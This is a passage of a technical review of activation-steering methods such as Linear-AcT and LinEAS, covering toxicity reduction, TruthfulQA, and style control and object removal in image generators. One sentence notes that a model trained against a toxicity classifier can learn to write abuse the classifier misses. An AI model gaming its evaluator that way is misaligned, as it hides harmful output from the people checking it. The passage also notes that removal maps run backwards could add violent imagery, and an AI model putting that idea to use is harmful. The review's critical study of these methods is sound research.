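| Qwen-7B, RealToxicityPrompts | 3.92 | 2.97 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.30 |
| Qwen-7B, TET | 25.16 | 20.68 | 16.04 | 15.39 | 6.59 |

LinEAS did well for such a small sample. It raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 0.7 and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point on every model. It clearly outperformed Linear-AcT on Gemma, where it left half as much toxicity as Linear-AcT did. On the other models, most differences between the two methods are within about 1.5 standard errors.

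Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS as often on a par with the reinforcement-learning baseline. That is fair for RealToxicityPrompts, but on TET the baseline left less than half as much toxicity as LinEAS did on both 7B models. Without a second judge, it is hard to tell how much of that gap is real improvement, because a model trained against a classifier can learn to write abuse that the classifier misses.

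Adding the instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each prompt increased toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts for three of the four models, including Qwen-7B, where it rose from 3.92% to 6.80%. The same instruction slightly reduced toxicity on TET.

### Which layers to steer

The comparison above applies Linear-AcT to the outputs of the attention blocks and LinEAS to normalisation layers. Results for both placements show how much the placement matters. The figures are again percentages of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, with 32 examples.

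| Model | No steering | Linear-AcT, attention | Linear-AcT, post-layernorm | LinEAS, attention | LinEAS, post-layernorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00 | 1.60 | 1.35 | 2.10 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 | 2.23 | 5.62 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92 | 2.25 | 2.77 | 2.00 | 1.88 |

Linear-AcT can make a model's text more toxic, even though its map is fitted to move toxic activations toward harmless ones. In the layers labelled post-layernorm, it raised DeepSeek-7B's toxicity rate from 4.30% to 5.62%, and from 18.62% to 24.29% on TET. ITI-C raised them more in the same layers, to 7.23% and 28.13%. Qwen-1.5B also became more toxic on TET under Linear-AcT.

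The label refers to different layers in different models. In Gemma2, these layers normalise the output of each attention or feed-forward block before the model adds it to the running total. DeepSeek-7B and the Qwen models have no such layers, and their code uses the name "post-attention layernorm" for the layer that normalises the input of the feed-forward block. The sizes of the fitted maps are consistent with this difference. Gemma's 0.24 million parameters correspond to two steered layers in each of 26 transformer blocks, and DeepSeek's 0.25 million correspond to one in each of 30.

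A map in Gemma's post-layernorm layers therefore changes a block's output, while a map in DeepSeek's changes the input to the feed-forward block, so its effect on the text depends on how that block responds. This may be why Linear-AcT fails on DeepSeek and LinEAS does not, since LinEAS's loss also covers the later layers, but nobody has tested this explanation.

When both methods were applied to the attention outputs, LinEAS had no overall advantage over Linear-AcT on RealToxicityPrompts. On TET it reduced toxicity further on three of the four models, but on the two 7B models it lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.4 and 2.2 points more than Linear-AcT did. Much of LinEAS's advantage in the main comparison therefore comes from working in layers where Linear-AcT does poorly.

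For Linear-AcT on a new model, the attention outputs are the safer place to start. The normalisation layers after each block are worth trying if the model has them, since both papers found them better for Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B. The feed-forward outputs look like a poor choice. On Llama3-8B, Rodríguez and colleagues found that steering there left more toxicity than steering attention and reduced MMLU accuracy by 3.4 to 4.6 points. Measuring toxicity on held-out prompts before using the maps is essential for any placement, because a good fit to the activations does not rule out a result like DeepSeek's.

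### How many examples to collect

The LinEAS experiments also include a version with 1,024 sentences per set. Each cell gives toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, first with 32 sentences per set and then with 1,024.

| Model | ITI-C | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 1.17 → 0.30 | 1.60 → 1.07 | 0.73 → 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.83 → 1.77 | 2.23 → 1.42 | 2.30 → 1.70 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 1.87 → 1.60 | 1.50 → 0.95 | 1.07 → 0.90 |
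| Qwen-7B | 2.97 → 2.33 | 2.25 → 1.65 | 1.88 → 1.52 |

With the larger sample, the toxicity remaining after Linear-AcT fell by between 27% and 37% on every model. LinEAS improved less, and on Gemma it did slightly worse, though the difference was within the variation between runs. With 1,024 examples, the two methods are about equal on RealToxicityPrompts. In the TET results that Rodríguez and colleagues report, Linear-AcT is slightly ahead of LinEAS on three of the four models, and LinEAS is well ahead on the fourth, Gemma. They nevertheless claim in a caption that LinEAS beats all other methods on TET by a large margin.

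With the larger sample, ITI-C reduced toxicity on Gemma more than either transport method. Its rate of toxic continuations was 0.30% on RealToxicityPrompts and 2.68% on TET, compared with 1.07% and 6.08% for Linear-AcT and 0.95% and 3.46% for LinEAS. Its MMLU accuracy of 52.0% was between theirs, and its Wikipedia perplexity was the lowest of the three.

ITI-C might have done better on the other models with more tuning. Rodríguez and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for all four models. At that strength, with 32 examples, each steered model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia than its unsteered version, so by their own measure of damage they could have steered harder.

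Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did tune each method for their test of gated steering, described earlier, which used TET prompts. In that test, plain CAA, which had badly degraded DeepSeek-7B when applied at a fixed strength in every layer, beat LinEAS on Gemma 2 and the 7B Qwen 2.5. CAST, which decides from the input whether to steer at all, left only 11.1% toxicity on the larger Qwen but 14.1% on Gemma. LinEAS may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained it for only 150 steps and steered the attention outputs.

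LinEAS is worth its longer fitting time when only a few dozen examples are available, especially on a model like Gemma2. With about a thousand examples, Linear-AcT removes roughly as much toxicity on most models and takes far less computing. Any comparison of these methods should include a simple steering vector with a properly tuned strength. TET is the better test for choosing between methods, since differences are easier to detect when 10% of the continuations are toxic than when 0.5% are.

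### Choosing true answers on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Rodríguez and colleagues used its multiple-choice form, which scores the model on listed answers instead of having it write its own. A program puts six sample questions and answers before each question, computes the likelihood of each listed answer separately, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. MC1 is the percentage of questions for which the model chooses the one correct answer. MC2 allows several true answers and measures their combined share of the probability.

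| Method | Gemma2-2B: MC1 | MC2 | MMLU | Llama3-8B: MC1 | MC2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 21.05 | 32.80 | 53.10 | 25.46 | 40.27 | 65.35 |
| ITI-C | 24.53 | 37.06 | 51.39 | 30.11 | 45.41 | 64.71 |
| Mean-AcT | 25.07 | 38.68 | 51.81 | 32.88 | 48.23 | 64.83 |
| Linear-AcT | 26.00 | 40.17 | 51.47 | 33.22 | 48.69 | 64.78 |

Linear-AcT raised the number of correct choices from 172 to about 212 on Gemma and from 208 to about 271 on Llama, while MMLU accuracy fell by 1.6 points on Gemma and 0.6 on Llama. The gains are substantial, but steered Gemma still preferred a false answer on almost three quarters of the questions. The comparison with ITI-C is fairer than the one on toxicity, because Rodríguez and colleagues chose the ITI-C strength that gave the highest MC1 while keeping MMLU accuracy no more than 0.1 points below AcT's.

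The truthfulness results give some evidence that rescaling helps. On Gemma, Linear-AcT beat Mean-AcT by 0.93 points of MC1, or about eight questions, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.20 over five runs. On Llama, the gap was 0.34 points, within the variation between runs.

Nearly all of the improvement on Gemma depended on steering every normalisation layer, including those before the blocks. When Linear-AcT was applied only to the normalisation layers after each block, which was the best placement for reducing toxicity, MC1 reached 22.45%. Applying it to the feed-forward layers gave 21.93%, and applying it to the attention outputs gave 21.71%. Tuned ITI-C did better than Linear-AcT in all three places. The robustness to layer choice that Rodríguez and colleagues claim as an advantage of AcT does not extend to this task, and the best layers for steering one behaviour may be wrong for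 another.

### Do the gains carry over to free answers?

A multiple-choice score shows which of the supplied answers a model assigns the highest probability. The model might give all of them a tiny probability and write something else when generating text freely. It could also become evasive and give answers such as "I have no comment", which is never false but is seldom useful, and which appears among the sample answers in the preamble.

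Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested free-form answers in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They work at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took no part in developing AcT, and used it as a baseline for their own method, A-LQR. At each layer, A-LQR measures how far the activations lie along the difference of means and adds a correction to move this measurement toward a set value. It calculates the correction from linear approximations of the later layers, so that small changes suffice.

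Two judge models rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The score is the share of answers rated true multiplied by the share rated informative, expressed as a percentage.

| Model | No steering | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 47.0 | – | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | – | 53.7 | 76.3 |
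| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | – | 55.9 | 84.7 |

Two of the dashes replace figures that are probably copying errors. The published scores for Linear-AcT on Llama are identical to those on Gemma, including the margins of error, and on Qwen-14B the two forms of AcT have the same rates of true and informative answers but different products of those rates. The third dash marks a method for which Skifstad and colleagues did not report a result on the 32B model.

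The remaining scores suggest that AcT does little for free answers. It improved them by 0.5 to 1.5 points, about as much as scores vary between runs. On Gemma, Linear-AcT raised the rate of true answers from 50.6% to 53.1%, but the rate of informative ones fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. A-LQR did better on the same questions, although it lowered MMLU accuracy by about seven points on each of the two Qwen models. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so AcT might do better with more careful tuning. Until someone shows that, the multiple-choice results are evidence only that AcT changes how a model ranks answers.

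### Larger models

Skifstad and colleagues also repeated the toxicity test, using 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the same classifier and five runs. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

| Model | No steering | ITI | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
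| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.96 | 3.64 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 1.62 | – | 3.14 | 0.22 |

The results on the two models from the original experiments broadly confirm those of Rodríguez and colleagues. Both forms of AcT removed most of the toxicity, and Mean-AcT again did at least as well as Linear-AcT. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but this check could easily miss a loss of a point or two, because unsteered Gemma scored 54.5% in one of Skifstad and colleagues' experiments and 51.9% in the other.

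The results on larger models are less reassuring. On the 14B Qwen, Mean-AcT had no benefit at all, while Linear-AcT worked well. Alone, this is the strongest evidence for rescaling on any toxicity test, but Mean-AcT's shift worked so much better elsewhere that I suspect a poor setting more than a theoretical limit of shifting. On the 32B model, Linear-AcT reduced toxic continuations from 37 to 31 in 1,000, a difference of less than two standard errors.

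The 32B model can be steered, since A-LQR reduced its toxicity to 0.22% using the same difference of means to find its direction. The problem must therefore be how Linear-AcT changes the activations, or the layers and settings that Skifstad and colleagues chose for it. However, A-LQR raised the perplexity of Gemma's output from 8.95 to 12.26, while AcT left it about the same.

Dixon and colleagues saw a similar failure on a small model. In their comparison, described earlier, AcT barely reduced toxicity on Llama-3.2-3B, while LinEAS cut it by more than half. No independent group appears to have published toxicity or truthfulness results for LinEAS on a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

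### Instruction-tuned models

Most people use instruction-tuned models, but the experiments so far mostly concern base models. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly. Four of its six authors also worked on AcT, so this is not an independent test, but its results are unfavorable to steering.

Researchers applied Linear-AcT, ITI and CAA to four models, SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3 up to 14B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. One task was to bring up one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or the colour red, in response to a general request like "Tell a story". A large judge model rated the text from 0 to 2. On base models, steering could induce the concept but made the text less fluent. Steered instruction-tuned models scored barely higher than unsteered ones, because they kept following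 the request without bringing in the concept.

Toxicity was less resistant to steering. Using TET prompts, Macocco and colleagues found that steering usually reduced toxicity at least mildly, even in instruction-tuned models. All three steering methods also reduced it more than written instructions or fine-tuning did, though instructions and fine-tuning were better than all three at inducing concepts.

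Their fine-tuning ran for only 30 training steps on a small add-on, so it does not show what more extensive fine-tuning could achieve. In the LinEAS paper, the reinforcement-learning baseline, which is also a form of fine-tuning, beat steering on the same prompts. There seems to be no independent test of Linear-AcT or LinEAS on toxicity or truthfulness in instruction-tuned models. All of these experiments use open models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

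### Can perplexity detect damaged text?

Macocco and colleagues also checked the RoBERTa classifier against their judge model. The two ranked 48 combinations of model and method by toxicity in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This supports using the classifier to compare methods, even if the two disagree about how much text is toxic.

Perplexity was a poor measure of fluency. When computed on the generated text with an outside model, as the AcT experiments do with Mistral-7B, its rank correlation with judged fluency was zero. Endless repetition has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. For example, when Linear-AcT steered SmolLM3 toward carrots, the model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Fine-tuned models sometimes wrote fluent but unusual sentences, which had high perplexity.

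This criticism does not apply to perplexity on Wikipedia, because the text is fixed and a steered model can't lower its score by repeating itself. But that perplexity, like MMLU, is a poor measure of what the model writes on its own, so an evaluation that relies on these two can miss the kind of damage a user would notice first.

The best easily computed substitute for fluency that Macocco and colleagues found is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number. Its rank correlation with fluency was 0.81. The ratio falls as texts get longer, so it is useful only for comparing continuations of similar length. Macocco and colleagues also doubt that it would detect damage subtler than repetition. The correlation comes from their experiments on inducing concepts, and it is still unknown whether the ratio works as well for detoxified text.

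## Controlling style and removing objects in image generators

AcT fits its maps to lists of activations, which need not come from text, so Rodríguez and colleagues applied the same maps to two image generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and FLUX.1 Schnell. They tried to add an adjustable amount of an artistic style, and to keep an object out of a picture when it appears in the prompt only as something to exclude.

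### How a diffusion model draws a picture

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by running the same network several times. In each step, the network takes the current noisy picture, the step number and an encoding of the prompt, and estimates which part of the picture is noise. The program removes some of that noise and passes the result to the next step. Many generators take dozens of steps, but the versions of SDXL and FLUX in these experiments need only four.

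SDXL already has a setting that controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Let e_prompt be the network's noise estimate with the prompt and e_0 its estimate without one. The program then uses

e = e_0 + w(e_prompt − e_0),

where w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 this is the ordinary estimate, and larger values exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The formula looks like a steering strength, but it scales everything in the prompt together. When Rodríguez and colleagues added art nouveau terms to a prompt and lowered the guidance from 6 to 1, the picture lost nearly all of its content. Guidance is therefore a poor slider for style alone.

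### One map for every position

SDXL's network is convolutional and represents the picture as a grid with a list of numbers at each position. FLUX's network is a transformer that divides the picture into patches and treats each as a token. In both, a unit has one activation per position. AcT treats positions like the tokens of a sentence. It fits each line to activations averaged over the picture, then applies the line at every position separately.

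Rodríguez and colleagues steered every normalisation layer in SDXL. FLUX consists of multimodal blocks, which combine text and image, followed by unimodal blocks. Steering the output of every block had the strongest effect, but changing the blocks nearest the end tended to spoil the picture, so they steered all the multimodal blocks and only the first 15 unimodal ones. AurA produced noisy images and ActAdd did not apply to this setting, so ITI-C was the only earlier method left for comparison.

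Averaging over positions suits styles better than objects, because a style affects most of the picture, while an object may occupy a small part. Suppose a unit has activation 10 wherever there is an elephant and 0 everywhere else. In three source pictures, the elephant covers 5%, 10% and 15% of the area, so the averages are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In three target pictures without elephants, the averages are all 0.

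| Map | Activation on the elephant | Activation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 |
| Mean-AcT, no limits | 9 | −1 |
| Linear-AcT, no limits | 0 | 0 |
| Either map, limited to [0.5, 1.5] | 10 | 0 |

Mean-AcT subtracts 1 everywhere, which barely affects the elephant but disturbs the rest of the picture. Linear-AcT switches the unit off because the target averages do not vary, which makes ω = 0. With the transport support that AcT uses by default for removal, nothing changes because 10 and 0 are both outside the range of the averages.

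In practice, both forms of AcT can remove objects, so the example must be incomplete. Perhaps the word "elephant" in the prompt affects activations across much of the picture before any elephant has taken shape, which would give the map a broader signal to correct.

### Maps and denoising steps

The AcT paper defines one map for each unit in each layer. Its notation has no index for the denoising step, which suggests that the same map is used at all four steps. But a unit's typical activation may change between steps, because the network's input goes from almost pure noise to an almost finished picture.

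A map shared across steps can miss differences that a separate map for each step would correct. Suppose a style raises a unit's activation from 4 to 6 in an early step and lowers it from 6 to 4 in a late one. If one linear map is fitted to both steps together, the source and target samples both consist of 4 and 6, so the map leaves every activation unchanged.

Each step also works on the output of the one before, as layers do. From the second step on, the maps receive a picture that they have already pushed toward the target, so they may overshoot in the same way as maps that ignore the layers before them. Fitting separate maps for each step, in order, would deal with both problems but require four times as many parameters. With only four steps, using the same maps at every step evidently works well enough to be useful, though a generator that takes 50 steps would be a harder test.

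### Adding a style

Rodríguez and colleagues used as their source 2,048 captions from COCO Captions, a collection of short descriptions of everyday photographs. They made the target by adding style tags to the same captions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote the tags for six styles: anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, impressionism, sketch and watercolour.

Apple's web summary of the work gives the number of prompts per concept as 32, but Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues write in the AcT code's documentation that they used "32 x 64 in the paper", or 2,048. The 32 in the summary is probably the size or number of the batches. Fitting AcT to only 32 prompts is unlikely to reproduce the published results.

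The test used 512 other captions, without tags. Rodríguez and colleagues scored the pictures with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, which are similar when a picture and a caption match. A picture counted as a watercolour, for example, if its vector was closer to that of "A picture of a watercolor" than to that of "A picture of something". They also measured the similarity between each picture and its original caption, to check that the content was preserved.

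On SDXL, Linear-AcT at λ = 1 raised the share of pictures in the desired style from about 12% to about 95%, and kept about 80% of the similarity to the caption. Its style score also peaked at λ = 1 on FLUX. ITI-C could also add a style gradually, but its best strength was 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX.

ITI-C also did well by these scores, so the argument for AcT depends largely on how the pictures look. Rodríguez and colleagues invite readers to compare them, and the table lists the problems they note in their examples.

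| Generator and subject | Problems with AcT | Problems with ITI-C |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, plane on a lake | Mean-AcT fails at art nouveau | Noise in art nouveau and cyberpunk |
| SDXL, fire engine | Mean-AcT fails at impressionism and art nouveau | Noise in art nouveau |
| SDXL, sandwich | – | Cyberpunk does not increase gradually |
| FLUX, zebras | – | Fails at anime and cyberpunk |
| FLUX, black cat | Weak sketch and watercolour | Fails at cyberpunk |
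| FLUX, lorry | Mild impressionism and watercolour | Fails at anime and cyberpunk |

On SDXL, Linear-AcT produced styles that Mean-AcT failed to produce, which is some evidence that rescaling activations helps. Unlike a shift, rescaling changes the differences between positions in a layer. Art nouveau, with its flat areas and strong outlines, may need such a change in contrast. But the evidence covers only two subjects and two styles, and Linear-AcT showed no similar advantage in the toxicity tests.

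Some of the style tags name subjects, which makes it harder to judge whether a map preserves content. The impressionism tags include "water lilies", "haystacks" and "Rouen Cathedral", the art nouveau tags include "female figures", and the cyberpunk tags include androids and rain-soaked streets. A map that matches these targets well should introduce some of their subject matter, so a haystack behind the fire engine would be a fault of the prompts, not the transport. The watercolour tags mostly describe technique, such as soft blending and dry brush strokes, and tags of this kind are better for changing only the style.

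### How much do the CLIP scores show?

The 95% figure comes from an easy test. A picture passes if it is even slightly more similar to a description of the style than to the vague alternative "A picture of something". About 12% of the unsteered pictures passed even though their captions mentioned no style. The score also can't distinguish a tasteful watercolour from an exaggerated one. Rodríguez and colleagues observe that ITI-C at its best strength tends to exaggerate a style and distort the content, yet it scored well.

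The 80% is also easy to misread, because CLIP usually gives a score above zero even to a picture and an unrelated caption. For example, if a matching pair scores 0.30 and an unrelated pair scores 0.15, keeping 80% of the matching score leaves 0.24, which is only 60% of the way from unrelated to matching. Rodríguez and colleagues shade a range of scores in their plots that are above zero but at which pictures have already lost their content.

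But part of the drop may be harmless. A pencil sketch of a cat on a laptop might match the plain caption less closely than a photograph would, even if the cat and the laptop are both clear. A natural control would be to have the unsteered generator draw from the captions with tags, then score those pictures against the captions without tags. If they also keep about 80%, the loss comes from the style, not the steering.

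SDXL encodes prompts with CLIP, which was also used to score the style of the images. For FLUX, Rodríguez and colleagues used the encoding from T5-XXL, a language model, and the style score peaked at the same strength. This makes the effect less likely to be specific to how CLIP represents prompts, though CLIP was still used for scoring.

### Removing an object that the prompt rules out

Many image generators draw a pink elephant when told not to, as Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed for Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3. In Apple's web summary, Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that text encoders may treat a sentence as little more than a collection of words. If so, they would encode "without a pink elephant" mostly as an elephant.

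Some generators let the user list unwanted things in a separate negative prompt. It usually works by replacing e_0 in the guidance formula with e_neg, the noise estimate for the negative prompt:

e = e_neg + w(e_prompt − e_neg).

When the guidance weight w is above 1, guidance moves the image away from whatever the negative prompt describes. At w = 1, the negative prompt's term, e_neg, cancels out. Distilled generators often run without guidance, which is equivalent to w = 1, so negative prompts often have no effect on them.

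Rodríguez and colleagues show pictures in which SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 drew a pink elephant, a gorilla or a white bear despite a negative prompt. These pictures are weak evidence that AcT is better than negative prompting, because they are selected failures and the measured comparison covers only AcT and ITI-C. The main prompts also mentioned the animal, in phrases such as "cannot be seen anywhere", so they conflicted with the negative prompts. Users of negative prompts would normally leave the animal out of the main prompt.

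To fit the removal maps, they again took 2,048 COCO captions. They made the source prompts by adding a request for the animal in one of ten wordings, such as "with a gorilla in plain view", and used the captions alone as target prompts, so the animal is the only systematic difference between the two sets. For the test, they added negated phrases such as "And a pink elephant is missing." to 512 other captions. The maps therefore had to generalize from requests for an animal to statements that it is absent.

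AcT removed the animals more effectively than ITI-C for the same loss of similarity to the caption. Comparing them at equal loss is fair because a method can also remove an animal by ruining the whole picture. ITI-C needed a strength of 4 on SDXL and 5 on FLUX, much higher than for styles, and on SDXL it often changed or blurred the whole picture. In one example it still left the gorilla in place.

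In the SDXL examples, Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT both removed the animals, so a shift seems to be enough for this task. At full strength, both sometimes changed other parts of the picture.

Objects were harder to remove in FLUX. Linear-AcT left a white bear in several of the published pictures, including one of a cake, and a gorilla in one of a sandwich. Raising the strength altered other content. ITI-C at strength 5 removed the animals from these pictures but also affected the rest of the image, so the AcT paper's statement that ITI-C "fails with concept negation" describes SDXL better than FLUX.

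Removal maps are more useful to someone who runs an image service than to its users. A user who doesn't want an elephant can avoid mentioning elephants, but the operator may want to keep certain content out whatever users write. The important test for an operator is therefore on prompts that explicitly ask for the object. Maiorca describes such a test with LinEAS.

### LinEAS on a one-step generator

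DMD2 is a distilled version of SDXL that can produce an image in a single step, so one map doesn't have to work across several steps. Using a single step also suits LinEAS, because training back-propagates through only one run of the network.

In the early version of the LinEAS paper, Rodríguez and colleagues steered all the normalisation layers of DMD2 toward five of the styles from the AcT experiment, leaving out impressionism. They trained the maps on 32 captions without tags and 32 with tags, for 1,000 steps with batches of four.

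CLIP's similarity between the pictures and the style prompt was 0.30 for LinEAS and about 0.29 for Linear-AcT. Both methods stayed about equally close to the unsteered pictures, which CLIP can also measure by comparing images. A gap of 0.01 can matter because CLIP typically multiplies similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so a picture with an advantage of 0.01 gets odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. But the average gap doesn't measure how many pictures look better to a person.

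Rodríguez and colleagues believe that the visible difference between Linear-AcT and LinEAS is large. A language model wrote 32 prompts for each style in a second set, which included robots, children's paintings and Salvador Dalí. Linear-AcT tended to give every picture in a style the same colours, such as dark blue and purple for robots, and its children's paintings were blurred and shapeless. The researchers describe the LinEAS pictures as crisper and more varied. They are describing their own examples, although the published set is fairly large, with nine subjects in seven styles.

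The small sample probably puts Linear-AcT at a disadvantage, since the AcT paper used 64 times as many prompts. The LinEAS preprint reports how large this effect can be on TruthfulQA.

| Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA | MC1 accuracy with 32 examples (%) | With 1,024 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Linear-AcT | 32.2 | 42.6 |
| LinEAS | 40.1 | 39.6 |

Linear-AcT made the model worse with 32 examples but overtook LinEAS with 1,024. The image comparison is therefore good evidence that LinEAS needs fewer prompts, but LinEAS might not keep its lead with 2,048 prompts.

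### What people preferred

To supplement the scores, Rodríguez and colleagues asked ten people to compare pictures. For each of the 100 combinations of 20 prompts and five concepts, they steered the original picture with ITI-C, Linear-AcT and LinEAS. The participants answered the question "Which image blends best prompt and style, while remaining faithful to the untouched output?"

LinEAS received 63.3% of the 1,000 choices, and the two baselines received 12.4% and 24.4%. The first figure is probably for ITI-C and the second for Linear-AcT, because the text lists them in that order.

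If people had chosen at random, each method would have received about a third. The 1,000 choices are not independent, because ten people judged the same pictures. But even if each of the 100 combinations counts as a single observation, the standard error is

√(0.633 × 0.367 / 100) ≈ 4.8 percentage points,

so LinEAS is about six standard errors above chance. For these prompts and concepts, the preference is clear.

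It is harder to tell why people preferred LinEAS, because a single question covered the prompt, the style and faithfulness to the original. The votes also depend on the settings of the other methods. The best strength for ITI-C ranged from 1 to 5 across the experiments on SDXL and FLUX, and a poor choice on DMD2 would have lost it votes. A better study would tune each method on prompts not used in the comparison, then ask about style and content separately.

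Maiorca reports the same 63.3% preference for LinEAS when discussing how to remove concepts from pictures. He attributes the preference to LinEAS staying closer to the original picture, and says it only matches the other methods at removal itself. The preprint's question was about blending in a style, so unless a second study produced the same figure, the vote is evidence about adding styles, not removing concepts.

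Rodriguez and colleagues make a stronger claim in the abstract of the published LinEAS paper, that LinEAS outperforms existing steering methods at both removing and adding concepts in one-step generators. The two accounts are compatible if "outperforms" refers to the balance between removing an object and preserving the rest of the image. Removing an object equally well with less damage to the rest of the image is an improvement, and in Maiorca's examples the object also disappears more gradually as λ rises from 0.4 to 1.

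### Running a removal map backwards

Maiorca also found that inverting the removal maps adds the concept. He speculates that this reflects a strong structure in the activations, but for a single unit it is what we would expect. The inverse of T(a) = ωa + β is

T⁻¹(b) = (b − β)/ω,

provided that ω is not zero. If T moves typical activations for pictures with an elephant to typical activations for pictures without one, T⁻¹ moves them back.

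Inverting a fitted map gives a slightly different result from fitting a new map in the other direction. In the four-sample example from earlier, the inverse of the fitted line 0.786a + 1.643 is 1.273b − 2.091. Fitting a line from the target to the source gives 1.1b − 1.4, which spreads the activations less. The slopes differ because a least-squares line reduces the spread of its outputs when the match is imperfect, and inverting the line turns that reduction into an expansion. An inverted map may therefore exaggerate the concept compared with a map fitted to add it.

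Inversion still works when the maps of many layers operate together, which is less obvious because each layer then receives inputs that were absent from training. Being invertible makes removal maps more versatile but also easier to misuse. Anyone with maps for keeping violent imagery out of an open model could try running them backwards to produce more of it.

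## What the fitted maps reveal about a model

A per-unit map has one slope ω and one shift β for every unit, which together describe how that unit's activations differ between two kinds of text. Researchers call these maps interpretable, but the word can mean three different things.

In the AcT paper, Rodríguez and colleagues call the transport strength λ a "continuous and interpretable knob". A setting of 0.5 always applies half of the fitted move, but the best setting for inducing concepts was about 1 for Linear-AcT and 2.5 for Mean-AcT.

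"Interpretable" can also mean that someone can read the parameters unit by unit. AcT and LinEAS are interpretable in this way by construction, because each unit's map doesn't depend on the other units. Clustered transport is less interpretable in this sense, because the shift it applies depends on the token.

Fitting a map cannot by itself show how the model produces a behaviour, because it only compares activations on two sets of texts. For example, if the toxic comments are also shorter than the harmless ones, or contain more capital letters, the map will adjust units that respond to length or capitals, even if those units play no part in writing insults.

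### Reading the map of one unit

In the four-sample example, the source activations 1, 2, 3 and 6 and the target activations 2, 3, 5 and 6 gave ω = 0.786 and β = 1.643. It is tempting to read β as the distance that steering moves the unit. But β is the value to which the map sends an activation of zero, which this unit never had. The average move is

m_b − m_a = β + (ω − 1)m_a,

which here is 1.643 − 0.214 × 3 = 1. If all eight activations were 10 higher, the map would make exactly the same moves, but β would be 3.79.

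Three quantities describe the map better than β does.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average move divided by the source's standard deviation | 0.53 | The two samples still overlap a good deal |
| Slope ω | 0.79 | Differences between inputs shrink by about a fifth |
| Squared distance left, as a share of the original | 0.23 | A straight line closes 77% of the gap |

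The slope ω = r(σ_b/σ_a) can be below 1 because the target is narrower than the source or because the two shapes match poorly. In the example both causes contribute, with σ_b/σ_a = 0.85 and r = 0.93.

Small shifts in a unit's mean activation may be noise. With 32 sentences on each side, the standard error of a difference in means is √(2/32) = 0.25 standard deviations. If none of a model's 100,000 steered units really differed between the two sides, about 5% of them, or 5,000 units, would still show a shift of half a standard deviation or more.

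The parameters of LinEAS must be interpreted more carefully because joint training also takes later layers into account. In addition, the sparsity penalty shrinks the parameters it doesn't set to zero. A common remedy is to retrain those parameters without the penalty, but Rodríguez and colleagues saw no improvement from this in the LinEAS preprint and left it out. Their sparse maps therefore understate how far each unit would move in an unpenalised fit.

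### Why a large shift may change little

The size of a unit's fitted β is no guide to the unit's importance, because units differ in scale. Suppose the next layer multiplies a unit's activation by 2. If the unit's activations were 100 times as large and the next layer multiplied them by 0.02 instead, the model would produce exactly the same text, but β would be 100 times as large and the remaining squared distance 10,000 times as large. Dividing the move by the unit's standard deviation removes this dependence on scale.

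It doesn't show how later layers respond, however. For small moves, the change in some output, such as the log-probability of an insult, is approximately

Σ g_m (T_m(a_m) − a_m),

where g_m is the derivative of that output with respect to unit m. A unit that moves by 5 with a derivative of 0.01 contributes 0.05, while one that moves by 0.2 with a derivative of 1 contributes 0.2.

The changes that maps make to different units can also cancel out. If the next layer uses only the difference between two units, and the maps raise both by 3, nothing changes downstream. Someone who read the two maps separately would think both mattered.

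LinEAS computes derivatives through later layers, but its loss depends on gaps between activations, not on the model's output. Even a large LinEAS parameter may therefore have little effect on the generated text.

### Toxicity reduction with 1% of the units

To find out how many units LinEAS needs, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted it to Qwen-7B with 32 toxic and 32 harmless comments, and increased the weight of the sparsity penalty in steps. They ran the series with three random seeds. They counted a unit as steered if its slope differed from 1 or its shift from 0.

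The 28 steered layers have about 100,000 units, so 1% is about 1,000 units, or an average of 36 per layer. The table shows results after 1,000 training steps. The last row is in words because the preprint gives those results only as plots and a description.

| Units steered | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts (%) | Toxic, TET (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 25.16 | 10.67 | 74.26 |
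| All | 1.88 | 15.39 | 10.83 | 73.56 |
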